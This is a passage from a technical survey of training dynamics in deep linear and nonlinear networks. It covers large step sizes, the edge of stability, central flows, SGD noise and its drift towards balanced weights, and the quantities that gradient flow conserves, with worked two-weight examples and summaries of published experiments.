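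They also tested the approximation on networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits. They trained each network with a step size of 0.001 and again with steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, and compared the runs at equal times. The loss and the weights differed only slightly between runs, for linear and other networks. This supports the flow as a model of training at that step size, but is little evidence about much larger ones. Gradient descent also cannot stay close to the flow for all time when the flow ends at a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, as it does from (2, 0) with η = 0.5.

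### How small the permitted steps are

The two-weight example meets the assumptions of all three theorems if it starts at a = b = 0.447, where the product is 0.2 and the loss is 0.32. The limit is (1, 1), where the stability threshold is η = 1.

| Condition on the step size | Largest permitted η | Steps to reach a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the limit (1, 1) | 1 | 3, with η = 0.5 |
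| *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* | 0.044 | fewer than 40 |
| Arora and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^-7 | about 10^8 |
| Elkabetz and Cohen | 2 × 10^-19 | about 10^21 |

The theorems guarantee the last two step counts. The first two are what gradient descent actually needs at the given step size, because the convergence theorem behind the second row gives no rate. That theorem's step-size bound of 0.044 uses the most favourable δ. The bound shrinks quickly as the imbalance grows. Starting from (2, 0), it is only 0.0045, about a hundredth of the step size at which the flow's end point becomes unstable.

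This bound on the step size shrinks roughly like N^{-3} as the depth N grows. The stability threshold at a balanced minimum of N scalar weights with target 1 is 2/N, so the bound is smaller than the threshold by a factor of about N^2. In experiments with 70 inputs, 210 random examples and a target of rank 2, the bound was 7.7 × 10^-4 for two layers, 1.3 × 10^-4 for three and 3.9 × 10^-5 for five. Gradient descent still converged with steps that decayed slowly from 0.01, which is 13 times the bound for two layers and about 256 times the bound for five. It diverged with a schedule that started at 0.05.

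## Experiments with large step sizes

The convergence theorems for gradient descent cover only small steps, often far smaller than the ones people use. With larger steps the loss can rise, the weights can oscillate forever, and a run that does converge can end far from the minimum that gradient flow reaches.

### Two weights that never settle

Start the two-weight example with a = b and take η = 1.1. The weights stay equal, and each step replaces a by

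a(1 + η - ηa^2).

No global minimum is stable at this step size, but the weights do not diverge. Starting from a = b = 0.5, they end up alternating between a = b = 1.116 and a = b = 0.815, so the product ab alternates between 1.246 and 0.663 and the loss between 0.030 and 0.057.

For general η, the two values of a have product 1/η and their squares sum to 1 + 1/η. On the line a = b, two steps multiply a small deviation from this alternation by 9 - 2(1 + η)^2. This factor lies between -1 and 1 when η is between 1 and √5 - 1, or about 1.236, so the alternation attracts nearby runs on the line for these step sizes. It also attracts runs that start slightly off the line, because two steps near the orbit multiply the difference a - b by about 3 - 2η. At η = 1.1 the two factors are 0.18 and 0.8.

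The loss rises on every second step, so it is not a Lyapunov function for this process. The weights stay bounded, but unlike under gradient flow, the gradient does not tend to zero and the weights do not approach a critical point.

At η = 1.25 the alternation becomes a cycle of four values, about 1.16, 0.66, 1.12 and 0.76. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows orbits of two, three and four steps for the same loss at η = 1.9.

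A flatter minimum could end the oscillation, but this example has none. Larger networks often do have flatter regions within reach.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) provided the first broad evidence in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They measured the sharpness during training and used the full data set at every step, which rules out batch noise as a cause.

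Cohen and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 nodes and hyperbolic tangent activations, trained to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With a squared loss and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost the whole run and stayed below 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the stability threshold 2/η = 200 partway through training. The weights then oscillated along the leading eigenvector of the Hessian with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic function, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped up. On a quadratic function the run would have diverged, but here the loss kept falling over long stretches, with many short rises. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 during this regime, which is called the edge of stability.

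In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300, the new threshold, so the larger step size had kept it from rising.

They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each with a squared and a cross-entropy loss, and in a Transformer trained on text from Wikipedia. The pattern has exceptions:

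- The sharpness rises little in shallow or very wide networks and on easy tasks. For networks with one hidden layer that fitted polynomials of degree 3, 4 and 5, it grew by factors of 1.2, 3.2 and 63.5 under gradient flow.
- With the cross-entropy loss, it often drops at the end of training.
- With rectified-linear activations, the oscillations sometimes begin slightly below the threshold.

Cohen and colleagues also solved the gradient flow with a Runge-Kutta method to see where gradient descent departs from it. For networks with smooth activations, the distance between the two trajectories stayed close to zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, then grew. For the Transformer, the trajectories separated from the beginning.

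The study also trained a deep linear network, the only one of its models that the earlier theorems cover. The network had 20 layers of size 50 × 50 and random initial weights, and its training data were 50 whitened examples with a random target matrix. The network's sharpness also rose to 2/η and stayed there, so the edge of stability can occur without activation functions, but the loss showed only a brief bump at each step size.

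Gradient descent can need a very large number of steps to follow the flow to the end of training. For a standard VGG image classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10, the sharpness along the flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below 2/η throughout would require η < 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, training took 329 steps.

The experiments show that gradient descent at practical step sizes can leave the gradient flow's trajectory partway through training. When it does, a proof about the flow's limit does not determine where the run ends or whether it converges. These results do not contradict the theorems about gradient flow, which describe only the flow, or those about gradient descent, which assume smaller step sizes.

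### Deep linear networks above the threshold

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, examined what happens when even the flattest minimum is unstable. They prove that, among the global minima, the balanced ones have the lowest sharpness. For N layers and largest target singular value σ_1, it is

N σ_1^{2-2/N}.

If this number is below 2/η, the sharpness never reaches 2/η in the experiments. For σ_1 = 10, this number is 20 with two layers and 64.6 with three, so deeper networks become unstable at smaller step sizes.

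Ghosh and colleagues' main experiment used three 50 × 50 layers and a target of rank 3 with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. The step-size threshold for a singular value σ is 2/(3σ^{4/3}), which is about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356 for these three. Between the first two thresholds, only the largest singular value of the end-to-end matrix kept oscillating. The second oscillated for a while and then settled. They explain that the step was too large for an unbalanced minimum but small enough for the balanced one. Two singular values kept oscillating between the second and third thresholds, and all three did above the third.

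They also prove that the singular values above their thresholds follow a two-step orbit around the balanced minimum. This orbit attracts nearby runs for only part of the range of step sizes in the theorem. For two weights with target 1, the range extends to 2√2, or about 2.83, but the orbit stops attracting nearby runs at 1.236. In their simulations, the orbit splits into longer cycles and then becomes chaotic as the step size grows.

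Endless oscillation also drives the imbalance to zero. With two weights, a step shrinks the imbalance only when the residual is nonzero, so some imbalance usually remains when gradient descent converges. If the weights alternate forever, the imbalance keeps shrinking. In the two-weight example with η = 1.1, it falls by 20% every two steps.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer nonlinear network on parts of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness stayed below the threshold with 100 or 200 images and reached it with more than 1,000. They compare this result with linear networks, where a small σ_1 keeps the sharpness low.

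The oscillations differ between linear and nonlinear networks. In a linear network, the Hessian at a global minimum has no negative eigenvalues, and the weights keep oscillating across the same valley. In nonlinear networks, researchers often find negative eigenvalues at the end of training. Ghosh and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that these let the weights leave the valley.

### Where large steps end

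If some minima are stable, a large step can take the weights to a flatter one than the flow reaches. Wang and colleagues prove this for a target number μ > 0 that the network represents as the inner product of two weight vectors x and y. If

η ≤ min{4 / (||x||^2 + ||y||^2 + 4μ), 1/(3μ)}

at the start, then gradient descent converges to a global minimum from almost every start, and the limit satisfies ||x||^2 + ||y||^2 ≤ 2/η. The second statement is the stability condition, since this sum is the sharpness at a minimum. The first is the surprising one. Near an unbalanced minimum the permitted step is almost twice the stability threshold, so the weights must leave that region before they can converge.

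In one experiment, the two vectors had ten entries each and starting norms of 18 and 0.09, with target 1. At step size η = 0.0122, the distance between the vectors fell from 18.0 to 0.015. Another experiment used starting norms of 9 and 1 and six step sizes. The three step sizes above the stability threshold near the start brought the norms closer together, while the three below it hardly changed them.

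They also ran the two-weight example from (4, 10) with η = 0.026. The calculation is short enough to follow by hand:

| Step | Weights | Loss | a^2 - b^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 10) | 760.5 | -84 |
| 1 | (-6.14, 5.94) | 703.0 | 2.37 |
| 2 | (-0.35, -0.04) | 0.486 | 0.12 |

Two steps of gradient descent from (4, 10) take the weights near the saddle at the origin, where they are almost balanced. They then approach a minimum near (-1.03, -0.97) with sharpness 2.0. Gradient flow from the same point conserves the imbalance of -84 and ends at about (0.11, 9.17), where the sharpness is 84. Gradient descent could not have stayed there, because that sharpness exceeds 2/η = 76.9. The loss falls in both of the first two steps, so a falling loss is not evidence that gradient descent is close to gradient flow.

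Wang and colleagues added a correction term of order η to the flow, giving what numerical analysts call a modified equation. From the same starting point, the corrected flow still ended near (0.1, 9).

The exact limit on the step size for this problem comes from Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*. With target 1, let s be the sum of the squares of all weights at the start and p the starting product. Gradient descent converges to a global minimum for almost every start if η is below

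min{1, 8 / (s + sqrt(s^2 - 16(p - 1)))},

and fails to converge to any minimum if η is above it. Near (2, 0) the limit is about 0.83, whereas the flow's end point from there becomes unstable at 0.45. On the line a = b with η < 1, the formula gives the earlier condition a^2 < 1 + 2/η.

Close to this limit, the preference for balanced minima disappears. Liang and Montúfar prove that arbitrarily close to any point on the boundary of the convergence region, some starting points lead to minima with arbitrarily large imbalance and others lead to the saddle. Starting points drawn at random from a tiny region there can lead to minima with any possible sharpness below 2/η, so measuring the initial weights more precisely does not help predict the end point. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights makes the boundary a fractal.

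Less is known about general matrices. Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound on the imbalance for any square target, but *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) points out that the bound assumes gradient descent converges, which they do not prove. In their simulations with a 6 × 6 target, gradient descent converged for suitable large steps, and the two factors ended with more similar norms.

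Zhu, Wang and colleagues also observe in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) that practical networks finish training with a sharpness just below 2/η, whereas matrix factorization often finishes far below it, as in the run from (4, 10). They construct a simple function on which training does end with a sharpness close to 2/η.

### Central flows

Gradient flow fails to describe gradient descent at the edge of stability, so *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with another differential equation. The new equation describes the path of the weights with the oscillations averaged out.

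Let w be the average position of the weights over a few steps, S(w) the sharpness there, u the corresponding eigenvector of length 1, and x the current displacement along u. Expanding the loss to third order gives

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + x S(w) u + (x^2 / 2) ∇S(w).

The second term changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The third keeps its sign, so swings in either direction push the weights toward lower sharpness. Damian, Nichani and Lee identified this feedback, called self-stabilization, in earlier work. It explains how the sharpness can fall back after crossing 2/η.

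Over many steps x averages to zero and x^2 averages to some variance σ^2. In the time units used for gradient flow, the average position then follows

dw/dt = -∇L(w) - (σ^2 / 2) ∇S(w).

Cohen and colleagues choose σ^2 so that the sharpness stays at 2/η, which gives

σ^2 = -2 ∇S · ∇L / ||∇S||^2.

If the sharpness is below 2/η, or gradient flow would lower it, σ^2 is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. Otherwise it removes from the negative gradient the component that would raise the sharpness. The loss then changes at the rate

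-||∇L||^2 + (∇L · ∇S)^2 / ||∇S||^2,

which is never positive, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The loss is therefore a Lyapunov function for the central flow, even though it goes up and down in the run that the flow models.

LaSalle's principle does not apply directly to the central flow, because the flow's right-hand side can jump when the sharpness reaches 2/η. The flow can also stop at a point that is not a critical point of the loss, as in the two-weight example with η = 1.1. On the line a = b with a^2 > 1/2, the sharpness is 3a^2 - 1, which reaches 2/η at a = 0.969. There ∇L and ∇S are parallel, so the projected gradient is zero and the central flow stops. Gradient descent alternates between two values of a whose average is 0.965. The formula for σ^2 predicts that each value is 0.142 from the average, and the actual distance is 0.151.

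The derivation rests on several assumptions that Cohen and colleagues do not prove:

- The oscillations are fast compared with the drift of the average position.
- A third-order expansion describes the loss well enough over the width of the oscillations.
- The sharpness stays at or below 2/η on average. This comes from observation, and the equation enforces it.

When several Hessian eigenvalues reach the threshold 2/η, a covariance matrix replaces σ^2. Three conditions determine this matrix: no Hessian eigenvalue rises above 2/η, the oscillations lie only in directions whose Hessian eigenvalue is 2/η, and the covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

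The experiments compared gradient descent with the central flow on six architectures, three for images and three for sequences. The image networks learned a subset of CIFAR-10 and the sequence networks a synthetic sorting task, with both squared and cross-entropy losses. In one run of a vision Transformer with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached that value at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction and the smoothed loss curve.

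The central flow becomes less accurate as the step size grows. With very large steps, gradient descent sometimes diverges partway through training, while the central flow never does. Large spikes and ReLU activations also cause errors, and the match is usually better for squared loss than for cross-entropy. The flow covers only full-batch gradient descent without momentum, apart from separate versions for two adaptive methods. Solving it takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could test only small networks.

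### Newer models of the oscillation

Several groups have since tried to model gradient descent at the edge of stability in other ways. *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes a differential equation for the steady phase, after the sharpness has settled at 2/η. It treats the entry into that phase separately, because any continuous-time model has difficulty following the fast, large changes in the gradient there. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the loss spikes and the rise and fall of the sharpness, which a central flow averages out.

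The threshold also needs refinement for other training methods. *The Road Taken* (2026) compares full-batch gradient descent with Adam, AdaGrad and two filtered variants on CIFAR-10. The methods deviate systematically from the thresholds that the theory of quadratic functions predicts, and the size of the deviation depends on the method. A corrected formula removes most of the deviation.

The cause of progressive sharpening is less well understood than its consequences. The central-flow derivation starts from the fact that the sharpness rises to 2/η and does not explain why it rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier work on self-stabilization. In a linear network that starts from small balanced weights, the sharpness has to rise because the balanced minimum is sharper than the region around the origin. No comparably simple account exists for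 the networks in the 2021 experiments.

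## Minibatch noise

When no single set of weights minimizes the loss on every example, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a constant step size never stops moving, however small the steps are, because each step uses the gradient from only a random batch of examples.

Two examples are enough to show this. Let both have input 1, and let their labels be 0.5 and 1.5. The average loss of the two-weight network is then

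((0.5 - ab)^2 + (1.5 - ab)^2) / 4 = (1 - ab)^2 / 2 + 1/8.

This is the usual loss plus a constant, so gradient flow and gradient descent are unchanged. SGD with batch size one draws a label y at random and replaces a with a + ηbr and b with b + ηar, where r = y - ab. The labels have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.

### What a random step changes

The loss can rise at any step size. At the minimum (1, 1) the full gradient is zero, but with η = 0.1 a draw of the label 1.5 moves the weights to (1.05, 1.05) and raises (1 - ab)^2 / 2 from 0 to 0.005. In general, let v be the variance of the batch gradient, meaning its average squared distance from the full gradient. The Taylor bound for gradient descent then becomes

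average new loss ≤ L - η(1 - ηβ/2) ||∇L||^2 + η^2 βv/2,

where β again bounds the curvature. Near a critical point the second term vanishes and the third does not, so the bound guarantees a lower loss on average only while ||∇L||^2 is larger than about ηβv/2.

The earlier proof that the weights stay bounded relied on a decreasing loss, so SGD needs a different one. In this example, as under gradient descent, one step multiplies the residual r = y - ab by 1 - η(a^2 + b^2) - η^2 r ab. If this factor lies between 0 and 1, the product ab moves part of the way towards the label that SGD drew. From (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the factor always lies in this range, so ab stays between 0 and 1.5. The imbalance never grows, so a^2 + b^2 never exceeds 5. With Gaussian label noise no such bound holds, because a rare, very large label can move the weights so far that later steps diverge.

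Minibatch noise can keep the weights from converging even when they stay bounded. Let δ = ab - 1 and S = a^2 + b^2. Near the curve of minima, each step replaces δ by about (1 - ηS)δ + ηS(y - 1), so the average of δ^2 approaches ηSs^2 / (2 - ηS), where s is the standard deviation of the labels. At (1, 1) with η = 0.1 and s = 0.5, this average is 0.028. The product ab therefore fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the loss averages 0.014 above its minimum. SGD could converge if one setting of the weights fitted every example exactly, because all the batch gradients would be zero there.

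### Drift towards balance

Each step multiplies the imbalance a^2 - b^2 by 1 - η^2 r^2, as under gradient descent. Without noise the residual r tends to zero, so the imbalance stops changing. With these labels r^2 averages at least 0.25 near the minima, however long training runs. With η = 0.1 the factor is about 0.9975, so the imbalance halves in about 280 steps. Fluctuations of ab increase r^2 a little, which shortens the halving time to between 230 and 250 steps.

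The weights therefore do not stay where the flow would leave them. Start SGD at (2.058, 0.486), the end point of the flow from (2, 0):

| Steps (about) | Imbalance | Minimum with this imbalance | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (2.058, 0.486) | 4.47 |
| 230 | 2 | (1.554, 0.644) | 2.83 |
| 470 | 1 | (1.272, 0.786) | 2.24 |
| 970 | 0.25 | (1.064, 0.940) | 2.02 |

Random steps average out for the product but still have a net effect on the imbalance, as a more unbalanced start shows. For a start at (10, 0.1) and η = 0.01, ηS is about 1, so each step moves ab almost exactly to the label drawn, and b jumps between about 0.05 and 0.15. The large weight a gains η × 0.05 = 0.0005 when b jumps up and loses η × 0.15 = 0.0015 when b jumps down, so it shrinks by 0.001 per round trip. The imbalance of 100 halves after about 18,000 steps. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with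 Label Noise SGD* (2026) reports this kind of effect in wider networks, where label noise makes the second layer oscillate and the oscillation gradually takes the network from the lazy regime to the rich one.

The drift also occurs outside linear networks. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider any loss that stays the same on each training example when one group of weights u is multiplied by a factor and another group w is divided by it. They model SGD with small steps as a differential equation with a noise term. For two single weights, they find that u^2 - w^2 decays exponentially, a result they call the law of balance. The decay rate is η/B times the variance of the derivative of the loss with respect to uw, where B is the batch size. In the example above, this rate is ηs^2 per unit of flow time, which again gives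 a halving time of about 280 steps.

The quantity u^2 - w^2 decays without any random fluctuation of its own, because each example's gradient, and therefore the noise, is perpendicular to the direction of rescaling. Only a second-order effect remains, and it always reduces the imbalance. Replacing minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions, a common simplification, changes the outcome. In simulations by Ziyin and colleagues, u^2 - w^2 stayed constant under gradient descent, decayed to zero under SGD, and grew without bound when they added Gaussian noise to gradient descent. When u and w are whole layers, SGD equalizes the gradient noise of the two layers, and their norms become only roughly equal.

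The order of the limits η → 0 and t → ∞ matters. For a fixed training time, SGD approaches the flow as η goes to zero, and the imbalance stays constant. For any fixed η, however small, the imbalance tends to zero as training continues, though a smaller η delays this departure from the flow.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) proves that in the limit of small steps, SGD with label noise moves along the set of minima according to a gradient flow on that set. For two weights on the curve ab = 1, this flow decreases ηs^2 (a^2 + b^2)/4, which is proportional to the sharpness. The sharpness is therefore a Lyapunov function for the flow, which ends at (1, 1) or (-1, -1). The paper also proves that this movement along the minima can help a model generalize. When both methods start in the lazy regime on an overparametrized linear model with d coefficients, of which only κ are nonzero,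 SGD with label noise needs about κ ln d examples, while gradient descent needs at least on the order of d.

### Noise that holds the weights at a saddle

Strong noise can also reverse the result that training avoids a strict saddle from almost every start. If the two labels are -4 and 6, which still average 1, and η is still 0.1, each step near the origin multiplies a + b by 1 + ηy, which is 0.6 or 1.6. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.96, so a + b shrinks in a typical run, although its average over all runs grows by 10% per step. The difference a - b also shrinks, since its factors are 1.4 and 0.4. From a = b = 1, SGD converges to the origin with probability one, while gradient flow on the same average loss stays at (1, 1).

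Ziyin and colleagues derive a critical noise level above which the weights collapse to zero and the network learns nothing. In the two-weight example, this happens when ηs^2/B > 2. With the labels -4 and 6 and one example per batch, ηs^2/B is 2.5, so the weights collapse. A batch of two would halve this to 1.25 and let the weights escape from zero. Collapse requires either noise that is large compared with the signal or large steps. With η = 0.01 and one example per batch, the labels would need a standard deviation above 14 for the weights to collapse.

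### What decreasing steps recover

The classical remedy is to shrink the step sizes η_k so that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite, as with steps of 1/(10 + k). The first condition lets the weights travel as far as necessary, and the second limits the total variance of the noise. Over stretches of fixed length in flow time, the accumulated noise then tends to zero as the stretches start later in training, so SGD follows the flow started from its current weights more and more closely.

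In the 1990s Michel Benaïm turned this observation into a counterpart of LaSalle's principle. If the weights stay bounded and the values of the loss at critical points contain no interval, then with probability one the loss converges and the weights approach the set of critical points.

1. Pick a level between two values of the loss at which there are no critical points. Among bounded weights with a loss near this level, the gradient stays above some positive number, so the flow lowers the loss at a guaranteed rate.
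2. Once the noise over a unit of time is too small to undo this decrease, the weights can no longer cross the level upwards.
3. Such levels exist between any two different values, so the loss cannot keep swinging between two values, and it converges.
4. The limit set is invariant under the flow, as in LaSalle's proof, and the loss is constant on it. Every point in it is therefore critical.

Under Wendin and Altafini's assumptions on the data, a deep linear network has at most 2^{d_y} critical values. The weights therefore cannot keep climbing from one critical point to a slightly higher one with the help of ever smaller noise, as they could if the critical values filled an interval. The end-to-end matrix then converges, as it does under the flow, even if the separate layers do not.

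Proving that the layers themselves converge is harder for SGD than for the flow. Łojasiewicz's argument bounds the length of the path, but noise can make that length infinite, because each step adds a random movement proportional to η_k and the η_k sum to infinity. These movements largely cancel. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent schemes for Lojasiewicz-landscapes* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) uses this to prove that SGD converges to a single point if the weights stay bounded, the steps decrease suitably, and the loss satisfies Łojasiewicz inequalities around its critical levels, as that of a deep linear network does.

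In the two-weight example, step sizes of 1/(10 + k) reduce the imbalance by only about 3% over all of training, because their squares add up to about 0.1. SGD then converges near the gradient flow's end point. With step sizes of 0.1/√k, the sum of squares is infinite and the imbalance tends to zero, but halving it takes about 10^120 steps.

Both theorems assume bounded weights. In the conference abstract *Gradient Descent and Stochastic Gradient Descent convergence for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, Nguegnang announces that SGD on deep linear networks stays bounded and converges to a critical point with probability one. The announced proof compares the SGD steps with trajectories of the flow, but the abstract does not state the conditions on the step sizes. The 2026 theorem by the same group covers an easier problem, because its loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights. A low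 loss then bounds every layer without the conservation law.

With a constant step size η, these proofs fail where they compare SGD with the flow. One unit of flow time contains 1/η steps, each adding noise of variance η^2 v, for a total of ηv that does not shrink as training continues. Given enough time, the noise can raise the loss past a level that the flow only crosses downwards. The weights at best have a long-run distribution, such as ab fluctuating around 1, instead of a limit.

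### One-way jumps to lower rank

SGD with a weight penalty and a constant step size η shows another behaviour that gradient flow cannot. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies matrix completion using networks with at least three weight matrices and a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. This loss has local minima whose end-to-end matrices differ in rank, and gradient descent stays in whichever minimum it reaches. Wang and Jacot prove that for small enough λ and η, SGD eventually moves from any local minimum to the neighbourhood of those with lower rank and never returns.

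Three equal scalar weights show why there is no way back. With target 1, each weight follows

da/dt = a^2 (1 - a^3) - 2λa.

For small a, the penalty term, which is proportional to a, outweighs the data term, which is proportional to a^2. With λ = 0.1, weights below about 0.2 shrink to zero. Drawing a different label changes only the size of the a^2 term, so if the labels are bounded, small enough weights shrink to zero whichever labels are drawn. The same happens to each small singular value of a matrix. With two layers, both terms are proportional to a, and there is no such threshold if λ is below 1/2.

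The downward jump depends on chance. If SGD samples entries from only r columns of the matrix for long enough, the penalty shrinks the other columns almost to zero. Wang and Jacot show that the probability of this is at least (r/d)^T, where d is the matrix's smaller dimension and T is of order 1/(λη) up to logarithmic factors. For a 2 × 2 matrix with r = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the bound is about 2^{-50}. With λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, it is about 2^{-50,000}. They acknowledge that the wait can be absurdly long.

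The experiments used larger steps, and the jumps came much sooner than the bound suggests. The task was to complete a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal, a small number ε at the lower left and an unknown upper right entry. The matrix has rank one only if the unknown entry is 1/ε. With three layers, ε = 0.25, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the network jumped to rank one around step 2,000. Additional runs branched off from this one with much smaller λ and η, so that the network could fit the known entries precisely. Those that branched off before the jump missed the unknown entry, and those that branched off after it found it. With ε = 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did.

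The theorem assumes that SGD draws each entry independently. In practice, training usually goes through the shuffled data once per epoch, so a long run of draws from the same column may be impossible. The theorem also implies that SGD eventually ends near rank one or lower, even when the true matrix has a higher rank, so recovering the right rank requires stopping in time.

### Bounded disturbances

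Control theorists ask how the flow responds to any bounded error in the gradient, random or not. They write

dθ/dt = -∇L(θ) + u(t),

where u is the error. The system is input-to-state stable if its distance from the target eventually depends only on the largest size of u, and is small when u is small. Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, shows that the loss serves as the Lyapunov function in such proofs. Along the disturbed flow,

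dL/dt ≤ -||∇L||^2 / 2 + ||u||^2 / 2.

In the two-weight example, ||∇L||^2 = 2(a^2 + b^2)L. So if a^2 + b^2 stays above some m > 0, the loss ends up at or below ||u||^2 / (2m).

For a general loss, Sontag requires the gradient's norm to be at least an increasing, unbounded function of the excess loss. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2024) shows that the same property holds for small enough disturbances even if this function levels off. Both results also assume that the loss goes to infinity as the weights do.

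A product of weights violates both kinds of assumption. At the saddle the gradient is zero while the loss is 1/2, and weights that start on the line b = -a converge to the saddle even without a disturbance. A bound on the loss also does not bound the weights. If a constant error of 0.01 acts on a alone, a grows by about 0.01 per unit of time while b shrinks like 1/a, so after 10,000 units a is about 100 although the loss is close to zero. Minibatch noise does not cause this growth, because it has no component along the rescaling direction, but rounding errors could.

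Robustness does hold for starts far enough from the line b = -a. De Oliveira, Siami and Sontag (2023), in *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow*, prove it for networks with one input, one output and any number of hidden nodes. For two weights with target 1, if |a + b| is at least α at the start, with α < 2, it stays so as long as the errors on the two weights have a combined size of at most

α(1 - α^2/4) / √2.

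The loss then ends up at or below ||u||^2 / α^2. The most favourable α, about 1.15, allows a combined error of 0.54. If training starts at a = b = 0.01, the theorem allows only 0.014. Networks with more inputs and outputs have additional saddles, and the paper leaves this case to future work.

These guarantees cover the worst case, so they are loose for SGD. With the labels 0.5 and 1.5, the worst disturbance comes from drawing the same label every time. The product then settles at 0.5 or 1.5, with an excess loss of 0.125. Random draws give an average excess loss of 0.014, about a ninth of that.

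### SGD and gradient descent on the same network

Corlouer and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. Their standard task had 12 inputs, 12 outputs and a target with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The networks mostly had two or four 12 × 12 layers and started from small random weights. SGD used one fresh Gaussian input per step and η = 0.005. They also simulated a stochastic differential equation that adds noise to the gradient flow, with the same covariance as SGD's noise.

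In a six-layer network whose target had five nonzero singular values, SGD learned them from largest to smallest, with the same plateaus in the loss as gradient descent, but took longer. The continuous model of SGD got this order right but not the timing. In one comparison, SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn all the singular values, while the simulated model needed about 30.

The noise itself follows the progress of learning. For balanced, aligned weights without label noise, Corlouer and colleagues derive that the noise in a singular value w of the end-to-end matrix with target σ has a variance proportional to

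(σ - w)^2 w^{4(N-1)/N}.

The predicted noise is small at the start of training, zero at the end, and largest at w = σ/2 for two layers and w = 0.6σ for four. The measured noise also peaked before the network had fully learned each singular value, even though the simulated weights were not exactly balanced or aligned.

In SGD runs without label noise, the largest singular value ended at 1.0, as it would under the flow. With label noise of variance 0.1, its final values followed a roughly Gaussian distribution. For the two-weight example, the paper's formula predicts a variance of ηs^2 = 0.025, close to the 0.028 calculated above for discrete steps.

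The drift towards balance was hardly visible in these runs. The imbalance changed little in absolute terms, and it fell relative to the size of the weights mainly because the weights grew. The small step size partly explains the slow drift. For two weights with η = 0.005 and label noise of variance 0.1, the imbalance would take about 280,000 steps to halve.

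## Experiments on nonlinear networks

Theorems about deep linear networks need not hold for networks with activation functions, so researchers test the predictions in experiments. Some predictions are qualitative, such as which patterns in the data a network learns first, and others are quantitative, such as the path of the weights or their final values. In small networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, experiments support the predicted order of learning. Measured values closely match the predictions only for the quantities that gradient flow conserves, not for the loss or the final weights.

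### What nonlinear layers conserve

With rectified-linear (ReLU) activations, gradient flow conserves only the diagonal entries of the imbalance matrix. Each entry is the squared norm of the weights into one hidden node minus that of the weights out of it. It stays constant because multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. In a linear network, hidden nodes can also be mixed with each other without changing the function, so the flow conserves the other entries too. With 100 hidden nodes, a two-layer linear network has up to 5,050 conserved quantities and a ReLU network has 100. Marcotte and colleagues prove that the list for ReLU networks is complete at any depth.

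The missing off-diagonal entries matter for boundedness. If two ReLU nodes both have incoming weight M and their outgoing weights are M and -M, their contributions to the network's output cancel and each node is balanced, however large M is. In a linear network, the off-diagonal entries of the imbalance matrix would be 2M^2, and the conservation law would limit M by keeping them constant.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, had already worked out the laws for the building blocks of practical networks:

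- In a convolutional ReLU network, the flow conserves one number for each hidden channel, the squared norm of the outgoing filters minus that of the incoming ones.
- An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, has four weight matrices Q, K, V and O. They affect the output only through the products Q^T K and V^T O. Each pair therefore acts like two layers of a linear network, and the flow conserves the full matrices QQ^T - KK^T and VV^T - OO^T.
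- A softmax layer turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every entry in a column of its weight matrix shifts all scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The flow conserves the sum of each column.

Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. This does not change the derivative of the block's output with respect to its weights, so the laws inside the block stay the same. But for residual ReLU networks, Marcotte and colleagues prove that no law links the last layer of one block to the first layer of the next. In a linear network, the squared norms of any two layers differ by a constant, so no layer can grow far beyond the others. A residual network has this guarantee only within each block. The analysis does not cover normalization layers, which most large networks use.

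### A sigmoidal example

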